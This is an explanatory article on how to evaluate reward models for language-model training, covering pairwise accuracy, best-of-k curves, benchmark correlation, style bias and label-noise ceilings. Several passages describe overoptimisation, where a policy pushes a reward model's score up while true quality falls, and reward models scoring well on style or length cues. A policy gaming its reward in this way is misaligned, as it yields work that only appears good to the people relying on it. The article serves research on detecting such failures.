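# How to score a reward model: pairwise accuracy, best-of-k selection, correlation, margins and calibration

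## What is a reward model, and what should a test of one predict?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response to it and returns a single number, a score for how good the response is. Developers of language models use this score where they would otherwise have to ask a person. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra output for the score. The responses come from a second language model, which researchers call the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

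The gold reward is the standard that a reward model's scores should match. It is usually human judgement, but in mathematics or programming it can be a check that the answer is correct, and in some experiments it is another reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed more labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. The choice of standard matters because, as Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, human preference does not always match correctness.

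Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took its present shape between 2019 and 2022. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early form. People pick the best of four responses, a reward model learns to reproduce their picks, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3, after ordinary training on answers that people had written. Human graders preferred the responses of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

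Some developers now use a judge model instead, a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare responses in text. Most of the same tests work on a judge model once its verdicts are converted into choices or scores.

### From preference pairs to scores

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses. A person or another language model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, calls this one of the simplest and most common forms of human feedback. Another textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), explains that comparisons are practical because they avoid the inconsistency of people's absolute scores.

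A label on a pair contains no score, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 in a statistics paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

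Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the reward model's score. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.04 gives 51%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) is log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)). The loss is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so a confident mistake raises the loss more than an equally confident correct ranking lowers it.

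Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score would leave the implied preferences unchanged. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the untrained policy's responses averaged 0, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* rescaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) warn in *RewardBench 2* that raw scores from different reward models are not comparable, because their ranges can differ widely and nobody can tell the range from a single score. To compare models on the same responses, they first converted the scores to ranks.

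### Two uses of the score

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the procedure as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training".

The other use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm that comes up most often in this literature. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity to maximise, for each prompt x, as

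E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

and average it over the training prompts. The first term is the expected score of a response y from the policy π. The second is a penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, the copy saved before this training began, and λ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there to preserve what the model learned earlier.

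KL divergence also roughly measures how strongly each use optimizes against the reward model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and only 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit on how far it can move the model. Gao and colleagues found that it reached a much higher KL than best-of-n did, both while responses were improving and when further optimization made them worse. They concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

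For test design, the more important difference is that best-of-n depends only on which response scores highest, while reinforcement learning depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Multiplying every score by ten would not change which response best-of-n selects, but in the reinforcement learning objective it would have the same effect as dividing λ by ten.

Overoptimisation means pursuing a reward model's score so far that the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall. It can happen in both uses because the reward model is an imperfect copy of the gold reward, and a hard enough search will find responses that the two score differently.

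### The test people want and the tests they can afford

Frick and colleagues say the ultimate test of a reward model is whether it leads to "good post-RLHF language model performance." Testing this directly means training a policy with the reward model and then measuring the policy, which they call prohibitively expensive. Their own experiment gives an idea of the expense. They could afford to cover nine reward models. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each, put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena (a website where visitors vote between two anonymous responses), and collected 12,190 votes over six days.

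Malik and colleagues report that their benchmark takes around 8 minutes to run on a typical reward model of 8 billion parameters, and that running it on 160 models took about 30 GPU-hours in total. By contrast, a single PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, and they did 17. Even then, a policy's poor performance may be due as much to the training settings as to the reward model.

People mostly test reward models offline, by running them over a fixed set of prompts and responses with gold labels and computing a metric. *RewardBench* (2024) is an early and widely used benchmark of this kind. Each item is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and the items span chat, reasoning and safety.

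Testing a reward model offline can also help locate its faults. An offline test can show that the model is weak on arithmetic, for example, while a policy trained with it would show only that something had gone wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes the purpose of such tests as finding out whether a training signal rewards the behaviour its designers wanted, and argues that this means examining the signal itself as well as the resulting policy.

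An offline metric helps someone choose a reward model only if it predicts the result of using that model, and the result that matters depends on the use. For best-of-n, it is the gold reward of the selected response. For reinforcement learning, it is the gold reward of the trained policy's responses, including kinds of response that the policy seldom or never wrote before training. Both differ from agreement with gold labels on a fixed list of responses.

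Part of the gap comes from the responses used in the test. Razin and colleagues point out that while a policy is being trained, the reward model scores only responses sampled from that policy (on-policy responses), whereas a benchmark's responses generally come from other models. If the two sets differ a lot, benchmark accuracy may be misleading.

*R-Align* (2026) reports a clear case in which benchmark scores failed to predict the result of training. It compared two judge models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar results on three widely used benchmarks. It then used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. This single comparison shows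 that benchmark scores can miss a large difference between judges, but not how often they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that ranking accuracy often correlates poorly with performance after RLHF, and a survey from the same year, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes the relationship as poorly understood.

### Five responses and four reward models

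An invented example illustrates how the metrics differ. Four reward models, M1 to M4, each score the same five responses, A to E, to one prompt.

| Response | Gold score | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.54 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 0.53 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 0.52 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 0.51 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The four reward models' scores are on a common scale set over many prompts, so M1's narrow range reflects how it scores these five responses rather than a difference in units.

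M1 ranks all the responses correctly but scores the best only slightly above the worst. M2 spreads the scores out but swaps the top two responses. M3 ranks A and B correctly, then puts E, the worst response, third and C last. M4 ranks A to D correctly relative to each other but puts E above all of them.

Readers may find it useful to decide which of the four reward models is best before computing anything. A reader who plans to keep only the top response will probably look for the highest score in each column. Someone who plans to train a policy on the scores has reason to look at all the scores in a column and the gaps between them.

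### Two meanings of "correlation"

Researchers who study reward models use "correlation" for both a metric and a way of judging metrics, and the two are easy to confuse.

As a metric, correlation measures how closely M2's scores and the gold scores in the table above rise and fall together. The result describes M2 and doesn't require selecting a response or training a policy.

To judge a metric by correlation, a researcher takes many reward models and records each one's benchmark score and downstream performance, meaning the quality of the responses it selects or of the policy it trains. Each reward model is one data point, and the correlation across them measures how well the benchmark predicts downstream performance. This correlation can be high even if the benchmark itself never computes a correlation with gold scores.

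Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on their benchmark, which mainly measures accuracy, correlate with downstream performance. Across 113 reward models, they compared the average benchmark score with the average result on seven tasks when each reward model picked the best of 16 responses. The Pearson correlation was 0.87, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. This result applies only to best-of-n selection, not to PPO.

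The agreement between two rankings can look much stronger or weaker depending on the coefficient used. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its ranking of reward models with their ranking by best-of-n results. The agreement is 0.92 by NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of a ranking, but 0.26 by Spearman's coefficient, which compares ranks along the whole list and is 0 when there is no overall trend. Two rival benchmarks in the same comparison reach 0.66 and 0.70 by NDCG, but their Spearman coefficients are just 0.09 each, which means almost no agreement in the overall order.

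Frick and colleagues used correlation in both senses. Within their test set, they used the Spearman and Kendall coefficients to measure how closely each reward model's ranking matched the ranking by human voters. They then compared those coefficients with the votes for the policies they had trained, and found "nearly zero correlation". Plain accuracy on the human preference pairs correlated best with the votes.

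That result does not apply directly to the columns of the table. It concerns rankings of 20 language models, each judged over many prompts, rather than rankings of single responses to one prompt. Nine reward models are also a small sample for estimating a coefficient. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs that the reward model has already sorted and does not use the scores themselves.

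## What does pairwise accuracy measure, and what does it leave out?

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the same order as the gold reward. Razin and colleagues define it for a single prompt x as

acc(r) = E over {y, y′} ~ D of 1[ sign( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) = sign( g(x, y) − g(x, y′) ) ]

Here r is the reward model's score and g is the gold reward. D is a distribution over pairs of responses, which determines which pairs are tested and how much each one counts. The sign of a difference is 1, 0 or −1, and the bracket equals 1 when the two signs match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy over many prompts is the mean of the single-prompt values.

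Most benchmarks start from pairs already labeled with a chosen and a rejected response, so they can use a simpler formula. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) divides the number of pairs in which the chosen response gets the strictly higher score by the total number of pairs. Guessing gets 50% on average. A tie counts as a mistake, so a reward model that gave every response the same score would get 0%.

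The five responses A to E in the running example form ten pairs. M1 orders all ten correctly and scores 100%. M2 gets only A–B wrong and scores 90%. M3 gets C–D, C–E and D–E wrong and scores 70%. M4 ranks E above the other four responses, so it gets four pairs wrong and scores 60%.

Those figures give all ten pairs equal weight. Other choices of D give other results from the same scores:

| Pairs in the test | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
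|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Neighbours only (A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E) | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| The four that include A | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| The six that leave out E | 100% | 83% | 83% | 100% |

M4 looks perfect if the test contains no response like E, because all its mistakes involve E. The same can happen with a real benchmark if its responses differ from those the policy writes.

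D also depends on how a benchmark averages its results. RM-Bench gives equal weight to its four subject areas, although it has 529 mathematics prompts and 129 chat prompts. Each chat prompt therefore counts about four times as much as each mathematics prompt.

### Why people use it

Measuring pairwise accuracy doesn't require a new kind of data. Preference labels already come as pairs, so a developer can hold some back from training and test the reward model on them.

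Pairwise accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores, not their scale, so reward models with very different score ranges can be compared directly.

Pairwise accuracy can also score judge models, even those that only name a winner. The correctness part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark has 32 responses to each prompt, which is too many for a judge model to compare at once. They added a pairwise version with five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Claude 3.5, acting as a judge, averaged 68% accuracy across the five subjects, and the best reward model averaged 69%.

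### Every swapped pair costs the same

M2 loses ten points for swapping A and B. A reward model that swapped D and E instead would lose the same ten points, although it would still put the best response first.

Pairwise accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the gold difference. M2's mistake involves two responses that differ by 2 gold points, while M4 ranks a response with a gold score of 2 above one with a score of 9. Weighting each pair by its gold difference would raise M2 to 94% and M3 to 76%, and would lower M4 to 47%, slightly worse than guessing. These weights can't be calculated from ordinary preference data, because each label records only which response won.

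Accuracy also leaves out the gaps between the reward model's own scores. M1 gets 100% with only 0.04 between its highest and lowest score. Liu, Yao and colleagues give a real example of a reward model scoring three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got 4.48. The same explanation with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" got 4.47, and a longer version with the same error got 4.66. Accuracy counts 4.48 against 4.47 as a full success, although under the Bradley-Terry formula a lead of 0.01 gives the correct explanation a probability of just over 50% of being preferred.

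Pairwise accuracy measures whether a judge model picks the right winner, not whether its reasons are correct. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained judge models that compare two responses on several criteria before naming a winner. When training rewarded only picking the right winner, accuracy on a set of human preferences rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the share of correct judgements on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A language model extracted the reference judgements for these criteria from people's written feedback, so they are partly machine-made.

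### Easy pairs and style cues

Liu, Yao and colleagues point out that benchmark builders often take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, to save money. A reward model can then get many pairs right by recognising the strong model's style.

Formatting can also reveal which answer is preferred. The usual example is *RewardBench*, where top reward models now score close to the maximum. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the preferred answer in RewardBench's mathematics pairs often puts the final result in a box, while the rejected answer puts it after "# Answer". A reward model could do well on such pairs without checking any mathematics.

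Length is a more general cue. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts showing that the longer response is chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets, so a rule that always picked the longer response would score in that range on test pairs from those datasets. Such a rule can do much worse where correctness decides the label. Frick and colleagues include a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably does little more than favour long responses, and it averaged 46% on their correctness pairs and 31% on the programming ones.

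### RM-Bench: crossing content with style

RM-Bench (2024) measures how much of a reward model's accuracy depends on style. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, programming and safety. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most pairs, so a reward model can't choose correctly just by favoring the stronger writer. For chat, the researchers inserted factual errors into good responses and had people check the results. For mathematics and programming, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had one correct and one incorrect answer. The safety pairs test whether a reward model scores a refusal above a compliant answer when the request is harmful, and below it when the request sounds alarming but is harmless.

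GPT-4o then rewrote the responses so that each existed in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Three styles of the chosen response against three of the rejected one make nine comparisons per prompt. The benchmark groups them by which response has the more elaborate style:

- Easy accuracy covers the three comparisons in which the chosen response is more elaborate.
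- Normal accuracy covers the three in which the styles match.
- Hard accuracy covers the three in which the rejected response is more elaborate.

A reward model that scored responses only on style, and chose at random when the styles matched, would get 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal pairs and 0% on hard pairs. Its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

The table below lists results from the original paper, along with newer ones from Wang and colleagues and from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

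| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | Liu, Yao and colleagues |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 | Liu, Yao and colleagues |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | Liu, Yao and colleagues |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
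| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B-40M) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training pairs | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | Wang and colleagues |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average in 2024, but its hard accuracy, which covers pairs where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, was below chance. In mathematics and programming it was only about 30%, so the model usually gave the wrong answer in these pairs the higher score.

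Average accuracy doesn't show how style affects a reward model. BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average, but BTRM does far better when the right answer is elaborate, while SOLAR does somewhat better when it is plain.

Wang and colleagues deliberately changed one reward model's style bias. They estimated how each training pair affected accuracy on easy, normal and hard comparisons, reweighted the pairs, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14 points on hard comparisons and fell by 14 on easy ones, so the average barely changed. The fall suggests that the original model got some easy comparisons right because of style.

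A reward model's hard accuracy can be close to its easy accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model in the table drops only 4 points from easy to hard, while the much larger INF-ORM drops 38. These figures come from Skywork-Reward-V2's developers. The gap varies across the series, and the smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, drops from 90.3 to 54.8.

Newer papers don't always compare against the strongest results. Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge model scored 75.7 overall on RM-Bench, the highest in a comparison that left out Skywork-Reward-V2.

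### When 100% is out of reach

In the human-preference part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, the gold label on each pair is one person's vote on Chatbot Arena. The set has 16,038 pairs labeled by 6,120 voters, and the accuracy calculation leaves out ties. The best result in 2024 came from an ensemble of judge models, which agreed with 68.6% of the votes, while the best single reward model agreed with 66.6%.

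Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people. If 80% of voters would choose y₁ over y₂, a reward model that scores y₁ higher will match a random voter 80% of the time, and no other prediction can do better. The accuracy ceiling for a whole test set is the majority's share of the vote, averaged over all pairs. If voters split 90 to 10 on half the pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half, the ceiling is 75%.

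One vote per pair is not enough to calculate this ceiling, so we know only that 69% was the best result at the time. Liu, Zeng and colleagues later reported 77.3% and 79.8% for two of their reward models. Frick and colleagues had warned that test pairs might leak into training data, so an independent check of such a large gain would be useful.

Researchers can estimate the ceiling on pairwise accuracy when several people have judged each pair. *TASTE* (2026) did this for AI-generated graphic designs, with five designers judging each pair. On average, 74.1% of the designers sided with the majority. A predictor that got every pair with a clear majority right and guessed on the split ones would reach 76.7%. The paper therefore treats any accuracy above 78% on its data as suspect, probably a sign of leaked test data or faulty labels.

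The ceiling also falls as the two options get closer in quality. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) measured how often single listeners agreed with the majority about which of two speech clips was better. Agreement was 88.7% on a dataset with many audible flaws and 76.4% on clips from commercial systems, even though the calculation included only pairs with a clear majority. This suggests that reward models for text may score lower on harder pairs partly because people find those pairs harder too.

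Noise also shrinks the differences between reward models. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong at random, and a reward model's accuracy on correct labels would be a. Its measured accuracy is then

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model would score 75% and one with a true accuracy of 80% would score 65%, so a real difference of 20 points would be measured as 10. Wrong labels are probably more common on close pairs, which makes the correction harder than this formula suggests.

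Not every benchmark has this problem. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) took the 50 RewardBench items that the top ten reward models most often got wrong and asked three annotators to judge each one. The majority vote matched the existing label on 98% of them. At least in that sample, nearly all the errors came from the reward models rather than the labels, so 100% accuracy was a reasonable target.

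### Exact match: every pair or nothing

Exact match, a stricter measure, is the share of prompts for which a reward model orders every pair correctly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) use it alongside pairwise accuracy in *CHEEMS*, a benchmark for Chinese. Annotators compare each prompt's five responses three at a time, in five overlapping groups, and an algorithm combines their judgments into one ranking. When the judgments form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, the algorithm treats those responses as tied.

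On the prompts from open datasets, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ordered 75.4% of pairs correctly but got every pair right on only 32.9% of prompts. The paper's own reward model, CheemsRM, reached 85.7% and 50.8%.

This set has about seven untied pairs per prompt. If mistakes fell on pairs independently, an accuracy of 75.4% would give an exact match of roughly 14%. The actual figure is 32.9%, so mistakes cluster on certain prompts. Some clustering is automatic, because one misplaced response can make several pairs wrong at once, as E does for M4.

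The two measures can also rank models differently. On prompts that people wrote for real use, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B had slightly higher pairwise accuracy than GPT-4o (73.1% against 72.7%), but GPT-4o had higher exact match (30.0% against 25.8%).

Exact match is more sensitive to faulty labels. If each of seven labels had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, even a perfect reward model would match all seven on only about 70% of prompts. Exact match also gives little information about how bad a failure is. In the running example, M1 gets 100% and the other three get 0%, so M2, which swaps the top two responses, gets the same score as M4, which puts the worst response first.

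## What changes when the reward model must pick the best of several candidates?

Best-of-k accuracy is how often a reward model gives its highest score to the correct or best one of k responses to a prompt. It is the same as pairwise accuracy when k is 2, but with more responses, mistakes in ranking those below the top one don't affect it.

It helps to look at the gold score of the chosen response as well, because accuracy treats every wrong choice alike. With all five responses from the running example as candidates, the results are:

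| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response chosen | A | B | A | E |
| Gold score of that response | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Best-of-5 accuracy | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 90% | 70% | 60% |

M3 beats M2 at picking the best candidate, although its pairwise accuracy is 20 points lower. M3's three mistakes are all among C, D and E, which it never chooses when A is available. M2 makes only one mistake, but that mistake is ranking another candidate above A, so it chooses the wrong one. M2 and M4 both get 0% accuracy at picking the best candidate, and only the gold scores show that M2's choice was decent and M4's was the worst possible.

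The comparison also depends on k. The next table averages best-of-k accuracy over every possible set of k responses from the five.

| k | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% | 100% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

M2 chooses wrongly only when the set contains both A and B, which is true of 10% of pairs but 60% of sets of four. M3 chooses wrongly only when the set contains neither, so it makes no errors on sets of four, because each one includes at least A or B.

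### From pairwise accuracy to best-of-k accuracy

Suppose each list has one correct response and three wrong ones, and a reward model scores the correct response above a given wrong one 90% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, the correct response would win all three 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). They aren't independent, because all three use the same score for the correct response. If that score is low, the correct response may lose to several wrong ones at once, so the losses fall on fewer lists and the correct response wins all three comparisons more than 73% of the time.

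A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Let the scores of correct responses follow a normal distribution with mean d, and those of wrong responses a normal distribution with mean 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then

pairwise accuracy = Φ( d / √2 )

best-of-k accuracy = ∫ φ(s − d) · Φ(s)^(k−1) ds

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(s) is the chance that a wrong response scores below s. The integral runs over every score s the correct response might get, and multiplies the density of that score by the chance that all k − 1 wrong responses score lower.

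| Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 if comparisons were independent | Best-of-4 with normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 62% | 24% | 37% |
| 75% | 42% | 54% |
| 90% | 73% | 78% |

The top row shows a reward model that gives random scores. It ranks the correct response first one time in four, since each of the four responses is equally likely to score highest. The result would be 12.5% only if the correct response had to win three independent comparisons, each with a 50% chance. The two calculations differ more on longer lists. With one correct response among 32, a pairwise accuracy of 90% gives about a 42% chance of ranking it first under the normal model, but only 4% if the comparisons were independent.

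Real scores needn't be normal, but pairwise accuracy still limits best-of-4 accuracy for any scores without ties. At 90% pairwise accuracy, an average of 0.3 wrong responses per list outscore the correct one. If those wrong responses are all on different lists, 30% of lists fail and best-of-4 accuracy is 70%. If they always occur three to a list, only 10% of lists fail and best-of-4 accuracy is 90%. At 75% pairwise accuracy, the range widens to 25% to 75%. The exact-match results in the previous section suggest that mistakes cluster on certain prompts, which would push best-of-4 accuracy towards the upper end.

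The conversion helps interpret published results. In most parts of Malik and colleagues' benchmark, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, one of the top reward models, gets 37.2% on the part that tests following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Under the normal model, that corresponds to ordering about 62% of pairs correctly.

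In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models on pairs and on lists with one winner and at least two losers. Accuracy averaged about 17.5 points lower on lists. The weakest scalar reward model, Tulu-v2.5-13b, got 54.5% of the harmlessness pairs right and 35.1% of the lists. If each comparison in a list independently had a 54.5% chance of being right, the model would get at most 30% of the lists right. It probably did better because every comparison in a list uses the same score for the winner, although the pairs and lists don't contain exactly the same comparisons.

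Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, used as a judge model, did better on the harmlessness pairs (65.3%) but worse on the lists (26.7%). Zhou and colleagues report that judge models generally lost more accuracy than scalar reward models did. The scoring rule may be part of the reason. A judge model passes a list only if it prefers the winner to every loser, and it has no single score linking those comparisons. A judge that chose at random in each comparison would pass only one in eight lists with three losers.

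### The best-of-k curve

A best-of-k curve shows the average gold score of the chosen response as k increases. At k = 1 the reward model has only one response to pick, so the curve starts at the policy's average gold score. Any rise above that average comes from the reward model's choices.

The obvious way to estimate the curve is to draw k responses many times and average the results. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a more efficient method, and refers readers to an appendix of *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a question-answering model that browses the web, for the derivation. It takes one pool of n scored responses and averages over every possible set of k at once. The responses go in order of the reward model's score, lowest first, and gᵢ is the gold score of the response at rank i. Then

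curve(k) = Σ gᵢ · C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed over i from k to n

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The reasoning, which *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) also sketches, is to fix the top response and choose the rest from those below it. The response at rank i is the top scorer in a set only if the other k − 1 responses all come from the i − 1 ranked lower. That happens in C(i − 1, k − 1) of the C(n, k) possible sets.

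With five responses and k = 3 there are ten sets, and the weights from the lowest rank to the highest are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. M2 ranks the responses E, D, C, A, B, with gold scores 2, 4, 6, 9 and 7, so its average is 0.1 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.5. M3 ranks them C, D, E, B, A, with gold scores 6, 4, 2, 7 and 9, and gets 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.7. The full curves are:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
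|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| M2 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| M3 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| M4 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

M2 is better than M3 at k = 2 and worse from k = 3 on, so the choice between them depends on how many responses one can sample per prompt. M1 always chooses the best response in the set, so its curve is the best possible. Its tiny score differences don't hurt its performance here.

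M2's curve peaks at k = 3, and M4's falls from the start. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that a curve can turn down only if the gold scores also turn down somewhere along the reward model's ranking. But a drop in gold scores doesn't always make the curve turn down. M3's ranking starts with gold scores that fall from 6 to 2, yet its curve rises all the way because the two best responses are at the top.

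Real curves also turn down. Frick and colleagues found this for many reward models on MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) plotted curves for three policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the reward model OASST-RM-2.1 and 512 stored responses to each of 1,319 prompts. As k grew, the chosen response's score kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The reward model's score can't reveal such a fall, because the highest score in a larger sample is, on average, at least as high as in a smaller one.

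A few practical points affect the estimate:

- **Ties.** *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which applies the estimator to images, gives every response in a tied group the group's average gold score. This has the same effect as breaking ties at random.
- **Noisy gold scores.** If a judge model's scores both choose the response and measure its quality, the result can be too high, as Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, show. Suppose four responses are equally good and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the four scores will then be about one point too high on average. Scoring the chosen response afresh avoids this.
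- **The size of the pool.** A pool of 32 responses gives no direct evidence about k = 100. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations the curve was still rising at k = 512, although their theory shows that it must eventually fall back to the policy's average.

### Three numbers from one curve

A whole curve is awkward to put in a league table. Frick and colleagues draw theirs from k = 1 to 32 and reduce each to three numbers:

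- Maximum achieved performance is the highest point anywhere on the curve.
- End score is the value at k = 32.
- Error with respect to ground truth starts from the difference between the gold score of the chosen response and that of the best response in the same sample. They square this difference and average it over samples and over all 32 values of k.

The same calculations for the running example, with k from 1 to 5, give:

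| | Maximum | End score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| M2 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| M3 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| M4 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 22.8 |

The maximum of a reward model's curve doesn't reflect any fall after the peak. M4's maximum of 5.6 comes from k = 1, where the reward model has no influence, so every reward model would get at least 5.6 on these responses. Subtracting the end score from the maximum gives the size of the fall, which is 0.5 for M2 and 3.6 for M4.

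In Frick and colleagues' data, each response is either right (1) or wrong (0), so the squared difference is 1 when the reward model picks a wrong response from a sample that contains a right one, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over samples, this error is the distance between the reward model's curve and the curve of a perfect chooser. The latter is also known as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is right.

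The end score uses less of the data than the other points on the curve. A pool of 32 responses contains only one set of 32, so each prompt contributes a single choice. Frick and colleagues have at most 512 prompts for each of their five subject benchmarks, so the end score on one benchmark has a standard error of up to about 2 points. A lead of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

### How far a small test reaches

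The formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, follows from the ranks. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. For a random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the chosen responses:

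log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

because the average of log u for the best of n is −1/n. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

| n | KL (nats) | Average rank of the chosen response | Choices from the top 1% of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80th percentile | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94th percentile | 15% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97th percentile | 28% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98th percentile | 47% |

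*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) derives the average rank, n/(n + 1). The last column is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If a reward model has a fault that affects only the 1% of responses it scores highest, that fault can affect about one choice in 25 with four samples, and a benchmark might well miss it. With 64 samples, it can affect almost half of the choices. Gui and colleagues make this point about reward model tests in general.

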